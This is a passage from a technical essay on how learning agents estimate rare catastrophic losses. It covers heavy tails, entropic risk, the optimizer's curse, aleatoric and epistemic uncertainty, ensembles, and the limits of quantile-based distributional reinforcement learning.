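Collecting data until the answer looks settled does not help. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, restates the theorem for agents that decide as they go when to stop sampling. For the same reason, data cannot bound the variance from above. This undermines the usual error bar, which is computed from the sample variance. After 500 clean plays, the sample variance is zero, so the error bar has zero width.

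When gains have a ceiling, as they do in the gamble, the impossibility applies only to upper bounds on the average loss. Large observed losses can still establish a lower bound. Without further assumptions, experience can therefore prove that a gamble is bad but not that it is good.

A known finite range for the losses is enough to escape the theorem, as *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) notes. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) lists a known variance parameter and a condition on the tail as other assumptions that existing methods use. With losses between a and b, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true mean within

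(b − a) × √(log(2/0.05)/(2n))

of the sample mean with 95% confidence. For the running gamble, b − a is 501, so 500 clean plays show only that the average outcome is no worse than a loss of about 29. Narrowing the margin to 0.6, enough to show that the gamble beats a sure gain of 0.4, would take about 1.3 million plays. The rule of three reached that conclusion after 2,500 clean plays because it used a stronger assumption, that the only possible outcomes are a gain of 1 and a loss of 500. Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for every distribution between them.

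### Why most heavy-tailed samples look too good

Even when the mean is finite, the average of a typical sample can be far below it. In a Pareto distribution with exponent k, the chance of a loss above x is x^(−k) for x ≥ 1. The mean is k/(k−1), which is 11 for k = 1.1.

Half of all samples of 500 from this distribution contain no loss above about 397. Losses above 397 contribute 55% of the true mean, so the average loss in that half of the samples is typically around 5. The CVaR estimate is even less accurate. At α = 0.99 the true CVaR is 724, but the estimate is the average of the five largest losses, which cannot exceed the largest one, so it is below 397 in at least half of all samples.

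The sample mean is unbiased because a few samples with enormous losses overshoot by enough to balance the many that fall short. An agent with only one sample gets no benefit from that balance. As the sample grows, the share of samples that understate the mean approaches 1/k for k between 1 and 2, which is about 91% when k = 1.1. More data shrinks the typical shortfall, but at k = 1.1, halving it takes about 2,000 times as many observations.

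In practice an agent does not know k and must estimate it from the same few large losses. An agent that treats a stable average as evidence of a thin tail will be wrong when the error does the most harm.

### Exponential objectives and exponential data

Entropic risk needs more data than CVaR because it can be sensitive to losses far too rare to observe. Consider episodes of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. One policy always returns H. Another returns H except with probability p, when it returns 0. The second policy's entropic risk is higher by

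(1/β) × log(1 + p(e^(βH) − 1)).

This difference becomes substantial when p is around e^(−βH). For β = 0.1 and H = 100, the agent would then see the failure about once every 22,000 episodes, on average. Such a failure changes the average return by only 0.005 but raises the entropic risk by 6.9. If the horizon doubles, the same increase in risk can come from a failure that happens once in 485 million episodes.

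Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, show that exponential growth of this kind is unavoidable in general. They measure regret, the total amount by which an agent falls short of the best policy while it learns. For any algorithm whose regret grows at the usual square-root rate over time, the worst-case regret must grow exponentially in |β| and H. In ordinary reinforcement learning, regret grows only polynomially in H. They also show that the units don't cause the exponential growth, since the logarithm in entropic risk returns the objective to the scale of the rewards.

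Later work has narrowed the gap between the number of samples known to be necessary and the number known to be sufficient. Earlier results put the number needed to find a near-best policy between the order of exp(|β|H) and exp(2|β|H). *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) builds on these results and derives a lower bound in terms of the largest achievable total reward, which suits tasks where the agent can earn rewards on only a few steps. When the agent discounts the future by a factor γ per step, 1/(1−γ) replaces the horizon H, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a sufficient sample size that grows like exp(|β|/(1−γ)). With γ = 0.99, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies that exponential by about 22,000.

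These are worst-case results, and an agent whose returns vary little will need much less data. The running gamble's returns vary too much for that. At β = 0.1, even a one in 6 × 10^21 chance of losing 500 would change its entropic risk from a gain of 1 to a loss of about 6. Choosing that β therefore makes the agent's decisions depend on probabilities that it could never check by experience.

### Choosing the action that looks best

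So far the agent has judged one gamble at a time. Suppose it now has 100 actions and tries each one 500 times. Fifty are safe and always pay 0.9. The other fifty are copies of the gamble in the running example, with independent outcomes.

About 30 of the 50 gambles will have clean records, and the chance that none does is around 1 in 10^20. Every clean gamble has an estimated gain of 1, which is more than 0.9, so the agent picks one of them. The true average gain of that gamble is 0.499. Minimizing CVaR leads to the same choice and a much larger disappointment, since the true CVaR at level 0.99 is a loss of 49.1.

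Each gamble's estimated gain is unbiased, averaging exactly 0.499 over all possible records. The error comes from choosing the highest estimate, which favours actions whose estimates are too high by chance. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper of that title. In one of their examples, three options have the same true value and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The option with the highest estimate is then overrated by 0.85 standard deviations on average.

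Rare disasters make the curse worse because luck is common. The agent has a 61% chance of being fooled with one gamble and a 99% chance with five. More data helps more slowly than one might expect, because a gamble with a single disaster in 6,000 plays still shows an average gain of 0.917. With 50 gambles, the agent has to try each action a little over 11,000 times before its chance of picking a gamble by average gain stays below 5%.

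Giving more trials to actions that look promising can backfire. Prashanth and colleagues propose an algorithm that removes the action with the worst estimated CVaR after each round and gives the remaining actions more trials. With the same total of 50,000 trials, it would typically remove all 50 safe actions by about round 62 of 99, since each looks worse than a gamble that has not yet failed. The extra trials in later rounds would reveal failures in many of the gambles, but by then no safe action would remain. Their guarantee that mistakes become exponentially rare as the number of trials grows assumes continuous losses. Even where the guarantee applies, its constants depend on the unknown distributions.

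Portfolio selection has the same weakness. Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2011), in *Conditional value-at-risk in portfolio optimization*, found that choosing a portfolio to minimize estimated CVaR magnifies the estimation errors, and that heavier tails make the resulting portfolios less reliable. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits (2010), in *Instability of portfolio optimization under coherent risk measures*, found that in the extreme case the estimated risk has no minimum. This happens when one portfolio beats another in every observed period and the investor can bet against the weaker one without limit.

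An agent that could borrow at the safe rate of 0.9 to fund a clean gamble from the 100 actions would see a profit of 0.1 per unit staked on every recorded play, although each unit actually loses 0.401 per play on average. Doubling the stake would double the apparent profit at no apparent risk, so the optimizer would keep raising the stake. A limit on borrowing prevents an infinite stake, but the optimizer will still borrow as much as the limit allows.

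Allowing for the selection loosens the bound only moderately. An agent that wants 95% confidence in whichever of 100 actions it picks can replace the rule of three's 3/n with 7.6/n, which raises the upper bound on the disaster rate after 500 clean plays from 0.6% to 1.5%. Mhammedi and colleagues make a similar correction for CVaR by adding a penalty that depends on how far the final choice departs from a distribution fixed in advance. For 100 equally weighted actions, the penalty is log 100, or 4.6. If the worst possible loss is 500, their bound guarantees a CVaR no worse than a loss of 49 only after about 62,000 clean plays of the chosen action, compared with 37,000 if there was only ever one action, and no running gamble is likely to stay clean for that long.

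Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards what the agent expected beforehand. The result again depends on the prior. With Jeffreys' prior, the agent rightly prefers the safe option, worth 0.9. But if its prior gives a 50% chance that the disaster is impossible, it expects a gain of 0.998 from a gamble with no disasters in its data, and picks the gamble.

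### People who learn from samples

The students who accepted a 10% chance of losing 32 also relied on small samples. They sampled by pressing two buttons, each showing a random outcome from one option, and then made a single real choice.

The pattern reversed when the rare event was good, so a taste for risk would not explain the results. When the options were a sure gain of 3 and a 10% chance of winning 32, 48% of those who read the odds took the gamble, but only 20% of those who sampled did. In all six problems, the two groups differed in the direction that underweighting rare events predicts, by 36 percentage points on average.

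Sampling error can account for most of the difference between the students who sampled and those who read the odds in the rare-loss problem. A student who stopped after 15 draws in total drew about seven times from the risky option, and seven draws miss a 10% event 48% of the time. Students who never drew the loss saw no risk in the gamble. Suppose that all of them took it, and that the students who saw the loss gambled at the same 36% rate as those who read the odds. Then 67% of the students who sampled would have gambled. The actual figure was 72%, a difference of about one student in a group of 25.

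## How much of the uncertainty is chance and how much is ignorance?

The students who learned by sampling were uncertain because each draw was random and because they did not know the odds. The first kind of uncertainty, called aleatoric, comes from chance in the world and remains however much data there is. The second, called epistemic, comes from not knowing how the world works, and informative data can reduce it.

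An agent knows that one coin is fair, but thinks a second coin's chance of heads could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. For the agent, both coins have a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss. But the chance of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024 for the fair coin and 1 in 11 for the second, because the second may be strongly biased. Ignorance of the coin's bias therefore makes the extreme run about 93 times as likely without changing the forecast for one toss.

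The law of total variance separates the two parts. Write θ for whatever the agent doesn't know, such as the coin's bias. Then

Var(L) = E[Var(L | θ)] + Var(E[L | θ]).

The first term, the aleatoric part, is the variance that would remain if the agent knew θ, averaged over the values θ might take. The second, the epistemic part, measures how much the expected loss changes with θ. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the variance of a single toss is 1/4 for both coins. All of it is aleatoric for the fair coin, while for the unknown coin 1/6 is aleatoric and 1/12 is epistemic. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the epistemic part would fall to about 0.002.

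The last two rows of the table apply the same law to the running gamble after 500 clean plays, for an agent that started with a uniform prior.

| Quantity | Share from chance | Share from ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| One toss of the fair coin | 100% | 0% |
| First toss of the unknown coin | 67% | 33% |
| Loss on the gamble's next play | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Total loss over the next 10,000 plays | 5% | 95% |

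Ignorance of the disaster rate accounts for almost none of the variance in the next play's outcome, even though the agent has never seen a disaster. Its share is larger over 10,000 plays, because good and bad luck largely cancel out while an error in the estimated rate affects every play in the same direction. An agent that looked only at the next play would wrongly conclude that it had almost nothing left to learn.

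### Disputes about the split

Researchers disagree on what the two terms mean. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a learner that has narrowed a coin's behavior down to two possibilities, always heads or always tails. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum here if it means disagreement between the remaining models, but close to zero if it depends on how many models remain. Other researchers define it by distance from the training data, and the example doesn't give enough information to measure it that way.

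Researchers disagree about which errors count as aleatoric uncertainty. When someone fits a straight line to curved data, some error remains however much data they collect. Some researchers call that error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while others don't because a better model could.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that a common definition of epistemic uncertainty contradicts the common way of measuring it. The proof's example is analogous to a car that trains only on dry roads, and whose tyres have a hidden property that determines whether they grip on ice but has no effect on dry tarmac. However far the car drives on dry roads, it learns nothing about that property, which a single drive on ice would fully reveal. Under the standard information-theoretic measure, all the uncertainty about ice is epistemic. By the textbook definition,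 more training data should remove epistemic uncertainty, but here it removes none.

Young therefore distinguishes ignorance that more of the same data can reduce from ignorance that only a different source of data can reduce. The boundary is gradual. If one drive in 10,000 is on ice, the agent learns almost nothing about ice until it has made thousands of drives.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes the confusion to using two words for many different quantities. It recommends starting from the decision and measuring uncertainty by the loss an agent expects when it acts as well as its beliefs allow. That seems right for the running gamble. An agent that plays once needs only the overall distribution of losses, whatever mix of chance and ignorance produced it. Separating chance from ignorance matters when the agent will play repeatedly or could gather more data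 first.

### How ignorance thickens tails

Suppose an agent has seen ten losses from a normal distribution, with sample mean m and sample standard deviation s, and wants to know how likely the next loss is to exceed m + 5s. If it assumes the fitted normal curve is exactly right, its estimate is about 3 in 10 million.

But ten observations leave both the mean and the standard deviation uncertain. Allowing for that, the quantity

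(next loss − m) / (s × √(1 + 1/10))

follows Student's t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails. A loss of m + 5s corresponds to a value of 4.77, which the t distribution exceeds with probability about 5 in 10,000. That is nearly 1,800 times the first answer. It doesn't depend on a prior, either: if many agents each drew ten normal losses and then an eleventh, about 5 in 10,000 of them would see the eleventh exceed their own m + 5s.

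The gap widens further into the tail. At m + 10s, the fitted curve gives a probability of about 8 in 10^24, while the t distribution gives 2.7 in a million. More data narrows the gap, but with 100 observations the probability of exceeding m + 5s is still about five times what the fitted curve gives.

If an agent minimizes entropic risk and its predictive distribution for losses is a t distribution, its risk is infinite for every β, because the t distribution's tail shrinks too slowly to offset the exponential in the objective. The losses themselves have thin tails, so the risk is infinite only because of the agent's ignorance, and it stays infinite after any finite number of observations.

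Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008) applies similar mathematics to climate policy. In his model, the value of one more unit of consumption grows exponentially as the logarithm of consumption falls, so it rises without limit as people get poorer. Even after Bayesian learning, uncertainty about the parameters of the economy and the climate gives the logarithm of future consumption a heavy tail, which makes the expected value of an extra unit infinite. Economists call this result the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it means that society should give up almost any amount of consumption today to secure a little in the worst futures, unless prior information rules those futures out.

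The main reply, from the economist William Nordhaus, is that the theorem depends on special assumptions, particularly that the value of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Someone who accepted that assumption would pay any price to remove even the smallest chance of ruin, but people routinely accept tiny risks of death for modest benefits. If the worst possible loss has a limit, the theorem's infinite result disappears.

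Once losses are capped, the result depends heavily on the cap. If the agent with ten observations sets β = 1/s and knows that the true mean and standard deviation are m and s, its entropic risk is m + 0.5s. Allowing for its ignorance and capping losses at 50 standard deviations above the mean gives about m + 23s, and doubling the cap gives about m + 67s. Nordhaus's objection rules out the infinite result, but the agent still has to choose a cap, and it can't determine the right one from ten ordinary losses. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas about fat-tailed uncertainty than to the particular form he had given them.

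### The chance that the argument is wrong

The t distribution allows for uncertainty about the mean and variance, but it still assumes that the losses are normal. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, deal with the possibility that the whole calculation is wrong. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

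A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe X if the report's argument is sound. Suppose this probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

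The estimate cannot be lower than the second term. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. With that figure and the same chances of a flaw and of a disaster given a flaw, the overall probability is again about one in a million.

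Flaws in scientific arguments are common enough to matter when estimating very small probabilities. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Their examples include the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The safety case for an earlier collider used about 30 steps to bound the risk at 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. Critics found a gap in it after the collider had been running for five years, but the corrected estimate was still very low.

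Extra uncertainty could raise or lower a moderate estimate, but it can hardly lower an estimate of one in a billion because there is almost no room below it. A serious objection is that nobody knows what to assume if the argument fails. The floor is proportional to P(X | not A), the probability of the catastrophe in that case, and Ord and colleagues acknowledge that this is the hardest term to estimate. The floor is therefore partly a judgement, but ignoring the term amounts to setting it to zero. A second, independent argument can lower the floor. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

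The possible flaw also affects repeated plays differently from ordinary bad luck. Suppose the risk of ruin per play is 1 in a billion if the argument is sound and 1 in 1,000 if it is flawed. Over 10,000 plays, a sound argument leaves a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruin. Including the possible flaw raises this to about 1 in 1,000, which is roughly the probability that the argument is flawed, because ruin is almost certain in that case.

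### How learning agents estimate the two parts

Most learning agents cannot calculate either kind of uncertainty exactly, so they compare the forecasts of an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same task. *JUCAL* (2026) describes how to interpret these forecasts. If every model gives all possible outcomes equal probability, their agreement suggests that the result is a matter of chance. If each model puts all its probability on one outcome, and the models are split evenly among the outcomes, the average forecast is the same but the disagreement suggests ignorance.

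Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the uncertainty due to chance (aleatoric) and to ignorance (epistemic) with only two neural networks. Each network predicts a list of quantiles of the return, as in distributional reinforcement learning. Half the average squared difference between the two lists estimates the epistemic variance, and the covariance between them estimates the aleatoric variance. The spread of a single network's quantiles is a simpler measure of chance, but it includes that network's errors.

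Their agent subtracts a penalty for chance from each action's value, then adds random noise that grows with its ignorance, so that it sometimes tries unfamiliar actions. They tested it on a small grid where a path along a cliff had an average return of 4.8 and a safe path always gave 4. Wind had a 5% chance of blowing the agent off the ledge. The agent learned to take the safe path, and it fell less often during training than a version that measured chance by one network's spread. Each fall only restarted the game, but if falls were irreversible, trying unfamiliar actions would be dangerous.

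*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) presents a method that penalizes uncertainty from ignorance as well as from chance. The agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot experiment. It applies a single risk measure to the range of outcomes its models predict, so it avoids both actions with unpredictable results and situations the dataset doesn't cover. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) reports that the method was competitive on deterministic benchmarks and beat earlier methods on risk-sensitive objectives in random environments. For an agent that must avoid mistakes, avoiding the unfamiliar is a better default than seeking it out, as long as its models' predictions differ in unfamiliar situations.

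*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) uses ten networks to drive a simulated truck across an intersection. The truck switches to a cautious backup policy when uncertainty from either chance or ignorance exceeds a threshold. In familiar traffic, moderate thresholds on both eliminated collisions over 1,000 test episodes but raised the average crossing time from 32 to 49 seconds. By the rule of three, 1,000 episodes without a collision are still consistent with a collision rate of up to 0.3%.

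Estimates of chance and ignorance may not measure different things in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues report image recognition experiments in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. They were also about equally good at detecting unfamiliar images, a task meant for estimates of ignorance (epistemic uncertainty).

### Tests in unfamiliar situations

Hoel and colleagues put these estimates to a harder test, in situations unlike the training data. They trained their agents with crossing cars that drove at up to 15 metres per second, then raised the limit to 25. Without a threshold on ignorance, collisions increased sharply. A strict threshold kept them close to zero, though the truck more often ran out of time before crossing. The agents had already experienced collisions with slower cars, so only the speeds were new.

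In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), Kenton, Filos and colleagues trained agents on a limited set of game levels and tested them on new ones. In the first game, the agent had to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid without touching lava. Even after training on 1,000 levels, a standard agent sometimes walked into lava on new ones. Averaging nine networks reduced these deaths considerably, as did adding a classifier that blocked actions it labeled dangerous.

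The second game was CoinRun, in which the agent jumps over lava to reach a coin. An ensemble of five agents did not die significantly less often than a single agent. The spread of their value estimates helped predict a fall one step ahead when the agents had trained on only ten levels, but it helped less at ten steps ahead or with more training levels. The short horizon limits its use as a warning, because an agent already in mid-air cannot avoid the lava without outside intervention.

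In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) let agents fail freely in simulated training before moving them to an unfamiliar setting where failure ended the episode. One task was to turn a corner without touching the edge of the road. Training cars were 0.05 to 0.1 units wide, and test cars were up to 0.2. The cautious agent penalized any plan that many members of its ensemble predicted would end in catastrophe. With the widest car, it collided much less than the other agents and was the only one to complete the turn. It did less well at balancing a pole. With the longest poles, it failed in nearly every episode, though later than the others.

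That agent had labels showing which training states were catastrophic. A second version had no labels and instead gave more weight to the worst predicted rewards. This was a poor substitute for labels on a running task with one leg joint disabled, where the second version reached a reward of about 750, compared with about 1,400 for the version with labels and nearly 1,200 for ordinary planning without any caution.

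All three studies therefore show that agents can sometimes recognize a familiar danger in an unfamiliar setting, but none tests whether an agent can anticipate a kind of catastrophe that is absent from its training data.

### When every member has the same gap

The running gamble is such a case. A common way to make ensemble members differ is to train each on a random resample of the data. If all 500 plays were clean, every resample is clean too, so every member predicts a gain of 1 with certainty. For two such members, Clements and colleagues' formulas give zero for both chance and ignorance. If the record contained one disaster, about 37% of resamples would leave it out, and the members would disagree. So the ensemble shows uncertainty about a disaster only after one has happened.

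Neural networks can also differ because they start training from different random settings. Young analyses this for a simple linear model with more adjustable parameters than observations. Training fixes the parameters in the directions that the data cover and leaves the others at their random starting values. The ensemble's variance on a new input is then

α² × (squared length of the part of the input that the data do not cover),

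where α is the scale of the starting values. The correct variance has the same form, with α replaced by the prior uncertainty about the true parameters. If a programmer sets α to half that uncertainty, the ensemble understates the variance by a factor of four. The disagreement does grow in unfamiliar territory, but its size depends on a setting that someone chose before seeing any data.

With other training methods, the disagreement can vanish. In one experiment, Young trained ensembles of eight networks on many versions of a problem like the icy road, where the data contained no information about the hidden property. The true epistemic uncertainty was always 0.368, on a scale where a fair coin toss has 0.693. The ensembles' estimate of it fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 as training continued, because all eight networks learned to give the same 50% forecast. The forecast was sensible, but because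 the networks agreed, the ensembles counted ignorance as chance. Comparing the forecasts with observed frequencies would not have exposed the problem, because the two matched.

Ensemble members can also all make the same error. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) shows this with regularization, a standard technique that favours simple functions. Regularization pulled every member towards the same overly simple curve, and the resulting error inflated the ensemble's estimate of randomness in the data. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that members of ensembles trained on data arranged as networks made very similar predictions, even where conditions had changed and their errors had grown.

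Disagreement can still be useful near the training data. In a test of models that predict how an environment will respond to actions, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.678 between disagreement and error in situations the task normally produced. Under random actions, which led to different situations, the correlation was 0.027. A disagreement threshold that works well in ordinary driving may therefore give no warning in unfamiliar conditions, where the agent most needs one.

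Hoel and colleagues keep their networks' estimates different from one another by adding to each network a second one with random, fixed parameters. Training can cancel out this addition where there are data, but not elsewhere. They found that if the addition was too small, the agents missed the danger from fast cars, and if it was too large, the task was harder to learn. They could compare sizes because they could test the agents against fast cars in a simulator. Nobody can make this comparison for a kind of disaster that has never been seen or simulated, so the size of the addition becomes one more prior assumption.

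## What does distributional reinforcement learning learn about rare losses?

Clements et al. and Hoel et al. built their uncertainty estimates on distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the whole distribution of returns for each action. Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates only the average. The agent can calculate CVaR or the probability of ruin directly from the distribution, so the method is an obvious candidate for avoiding rare losses. These estimates depend on how the agent builds and stores the distribution.

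### Building a distribution one step at a time

Suppose a delivery van drives down a road and always incurs a loss of 1. Nine trips in ten end there, and the rest continue over an icy bridge. On the bridge, the van has a 99% chance of crossing without loss and a 1% chance of crashing and losing 500. The agent discounts later losses by a factor γ = 0.9. If it already knows the distribution of losses on the bridge, it can calculate the distribution for the road in four steps.

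1. Take the losses that can follow. On the bridge these are 0 with probability 0.99 and 500 with probability 0.01. If the trip has ended, the loss is 0.
2. Multiply them by γ, which turns 500 into 450.
3. Add the immediate loss of 1, which gives 1 and 451.
4. Weight them by the chance of reaching each next state. A loss of 451 has probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and a loss of 1 has probability 0.999.

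This is the distributional Bellman update. In symbols, the loss from a state has the same distribution as

immediate loss + γ × (loss from the next state).

An ordinary Bellman update would keep only the average, 1.45. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) proved in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* that, for a fixed policy, repeated distributional updates converge on the true distribution from any starting guess. This happens because step 2 shrinks the gap between any two guesses by the factor γ, and the other steps never widen it.

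The guarantee weakens when the agent changes its policy as it learns. In one of the paper's examples, one action always gives a reward of 0 and another gives 1 or -1 with equal probability. Both actions average 0, and under some tie-breaking rules the learned distribution alternates forever between no chance of a loss and a 50% chance of losing 1, even though the estimated average is always correct.

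A real agent does not know the probabilities in step 4, so it learns from one transition at a time. After each transition, it moves its estimate for the road slightly towards the discounted and shifted estimate for wherever it ended up. Learning from one's own estimates is called bootstrapping, and it helps with rare losses. An agent that has crossed the bridge 2,000 times from other roads has probably seen about 20 crashes. After 200 trips down a new road, it can estimate the risk there at about 1 in 1,000, even though there is an 82% chance that none of those 200 trips included a crash.

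### Three ways to store the result

A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution, so each algorithm stores an approximation. The three standard algorithms all extend DQN, a neural network that DeepMind trained to play Atari games by estimating the average return of each action.

C51, which Bellemare and colleagues introduced, fixes 51 possible returns in advance and learns their probabilities. In their experiments, these returns ranged from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4. When an update produces a value between two of them, the algorithm splits that value's probability between the two, so a loss of 3.1 becomes a 25% chance of 2.8 and a 75% chance of 3.2. The split preserves the average but increases the variance.

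C51 moves any outcome outside its range to the nearest end. In the running gamble, it would record the loss of 500 as a loss of 10. It would then estimate the average gain as 0.989 instead of 0.499. It would estimate the CVaR at level 0.95 as a gain of about 0.6 instead of a loss of 9, so a risk-averse agent would prefer the gamble to a sure gain of 0.4. The designer could widen the range to 500 in each direction, but the 51 values would then lie 20 apart, and C51 would represent a sure gain of 1 as a 5% chance of gaining 20. C51 can represent a very small probability of a loss, but only if the designer chose a range that includes that loss.

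Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, reversed the arrangement. Their algorithm, QR-DQN, fixes the probabilities and learns the values. With m quantiles, each has weight 1/m, and the i-th one estimates the quantile at level

(2i − 1)/(2m).

QR-DQN's quantile levels are the midpoints of m equal slices of probability. It doesn't need a preset range of returns, so it could store a loss of 500 or of five million.

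*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) presents IQN, which learns the whole quantile function. The network takes a level between 0 and 1 as an extra input and returns the corresponding quantile. It is trained on randomly drawn levels.

To estimate CVaR at level α, C51 works down from its largest loss until it has covered the worst 1−α of the probability, then takes the probability-weighted average of those losses. QR-DQN averages its highest quantiles. IQN draws K levels at random between α and 1 and averages the corresponding quantiles. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies IQN's method directly to losses. The agent then picks the action with the lowest estimated CVaR.

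The random draws can miss rare losses. Dabney, Ostrovski and their colleagues used K = 32 draws. Suppose an IQN agent has learned the running gamble perfectly and minimizes CVaR at level 0.9, which for this gamble is a loss of 4. Each draw has only a 1% chance of landing above 0.999, the range that contains the disaster. In 72% of decisions, none of the 32 draws lands there, so the gamble looks like a sure gain of 1 and the agent takes it. This is easy to fix by using more draws or spreading them evenly, but only if someone notices the problem.

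These algorithms became known for their average scores. On 57 Atari games, the median score as a share of human performance was 79% for DQN, 178% for C51, 193% for QR-DQN and 218% for IQN, all choosing actions by their estimated average. In tests of two risk-averse IQN policies on six games, average scores rose in two games, while the more cautious policy lost points in two others. The IQN paper suggests that caution may simply keep the player alive longer. Neither set of results tests whether the learned tails are accurate.

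### Disasters that fall between the quantiles

With 51 quantiles, the highest level QR-DQN estimates is 1 − 1/102, or about 0.990. The disaster in the running gamble example has probability 0.001, so it lies entirely above that level, and QR-DQN cannot represent it even with unlimited data.

The learning rule raises the estimated quantile at level τ by τ times the step size whenever a loss exceeds it, and lowers it by (1−τ) times the step size whenever a loss falls below it. For the highest of 51 quantiles, about 101 plays without a disaster undo the effect of one disaster. Disasters are about 1,000 plays apart, so the estimate falls back to a gain of 1 long before the next one.

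Representing a disaster with probability p takes more than 1/(2p) evenly spaced quantiles for every action in every state. That means more than 500 for a risk of one in a thousand and more than 500,000 for one in a million. Just above this minimum, the estimate is still crude. With 501 quantiles, the disaster gets a weight of 1/501, about twice its true probability, and the estimated average gain falls from 1 to exactly 0. A risk-neutral agent would then refuse a gamble it should accept. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) points out that, in general, a finite set of quantiles does not contain enough information to recover the average exactly.

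IQN has no fixed quantile levels, but it rarely trains on extreme ones. In the IQN experiments on Atari, eight random levels per update were enough for most of the benefit. With eight, a level above 0.999 comes up about once in 125 updates. At tail levels it has not sampled, the network interpolates, so its estimate of a sudden jump from a gain of 1 to a loss of 500 depends on how smooth its learned function is.

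A designer could place more of the levels near 1. Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023) note in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* that their convergence proof also holds for other levels, and that the midpoints minimize their bound on the average error. The usual spacing is therefore a good default when all outcomes matter equally, but a poor one when the concern is the worst 1%.

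### How bootstrapping spreads the error

Limited resolution causes larger errors when an agent learns from its own estimates. Suppose the van drives 100 stretches of road, each with a 0.5% chance of a crash that causes a loss of 500 and ends the trip, with no other losses and no discounting. The chance of a crash somewhere on the trip is 39%. An agent that learned from complete trips would easily detect this risk, since about 20 of its 51 quantiles would equal the crash loss.

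A bootstrapping agent learns backward from the end of the trip. On the last stretch, the 0.5% crash risk is too small for 51 quantiles to represent, so the learned distribution contains no crash. On the stretch before, the update combines another 0.5% risk with a future that appears safe, and the estimated risk is again zero. The same happens on every earlier stretch, so at the start of the trip the agent estimates the total crash risk as zero when it is actually 39%.

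The table gives the risks that a quantile agent would settle on with unlimited data, calculated from the update rule.

| Number of quantiles | Disaster in one play of the gamble (truth 0.1%) | Crash within 100 stretches (truth 39%) |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 0 | 50% |
| 501 | 0.2% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 39% |

With 200 quantiles the estimated crash risk is too high, because the rounding now adds a little at each stretch.

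The underlying problem is that the quantiles of a mixture depend on more than the quantiles of its parts. For example, the median losses on two roads don't determine the median loss for a driver who picks one of them at random. Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that, within a wide class of statistics, only moments, such as the average and the average square, can be computed exactly with Bellman updates. *Bellman Unbiasedness* (2024) proves that storing other statistics alongside the quantiles does not make the quantiles exact.

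Rowland and Munos's team proved that quantile learning converges with probability 1, but to a fixed point of the rounded update, which is generally not the true distribution. In their example, an agent moves at random between a state with a reward of 2 and a state with a reward of −1, with γ = 0.9. With two quantiles, the learned distribution puts half its probability on a return of 20, which the agent could get only by staying in the first state forever. The higher quantile updates from itself, so nothing corrects it. With 100 quantiles, the rest of the distribution is nearly right, but one quantile is still at 20.

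If the signs were reversed, that quantile would be a spurious loss of 20. It would barely affect the average, but it would entirely determine the CVaR at level 0.99.

The paper also bounds the average distance between the learned and true quantiles by

(largest possible return − smallest possible return) / (2m(1−γ)).

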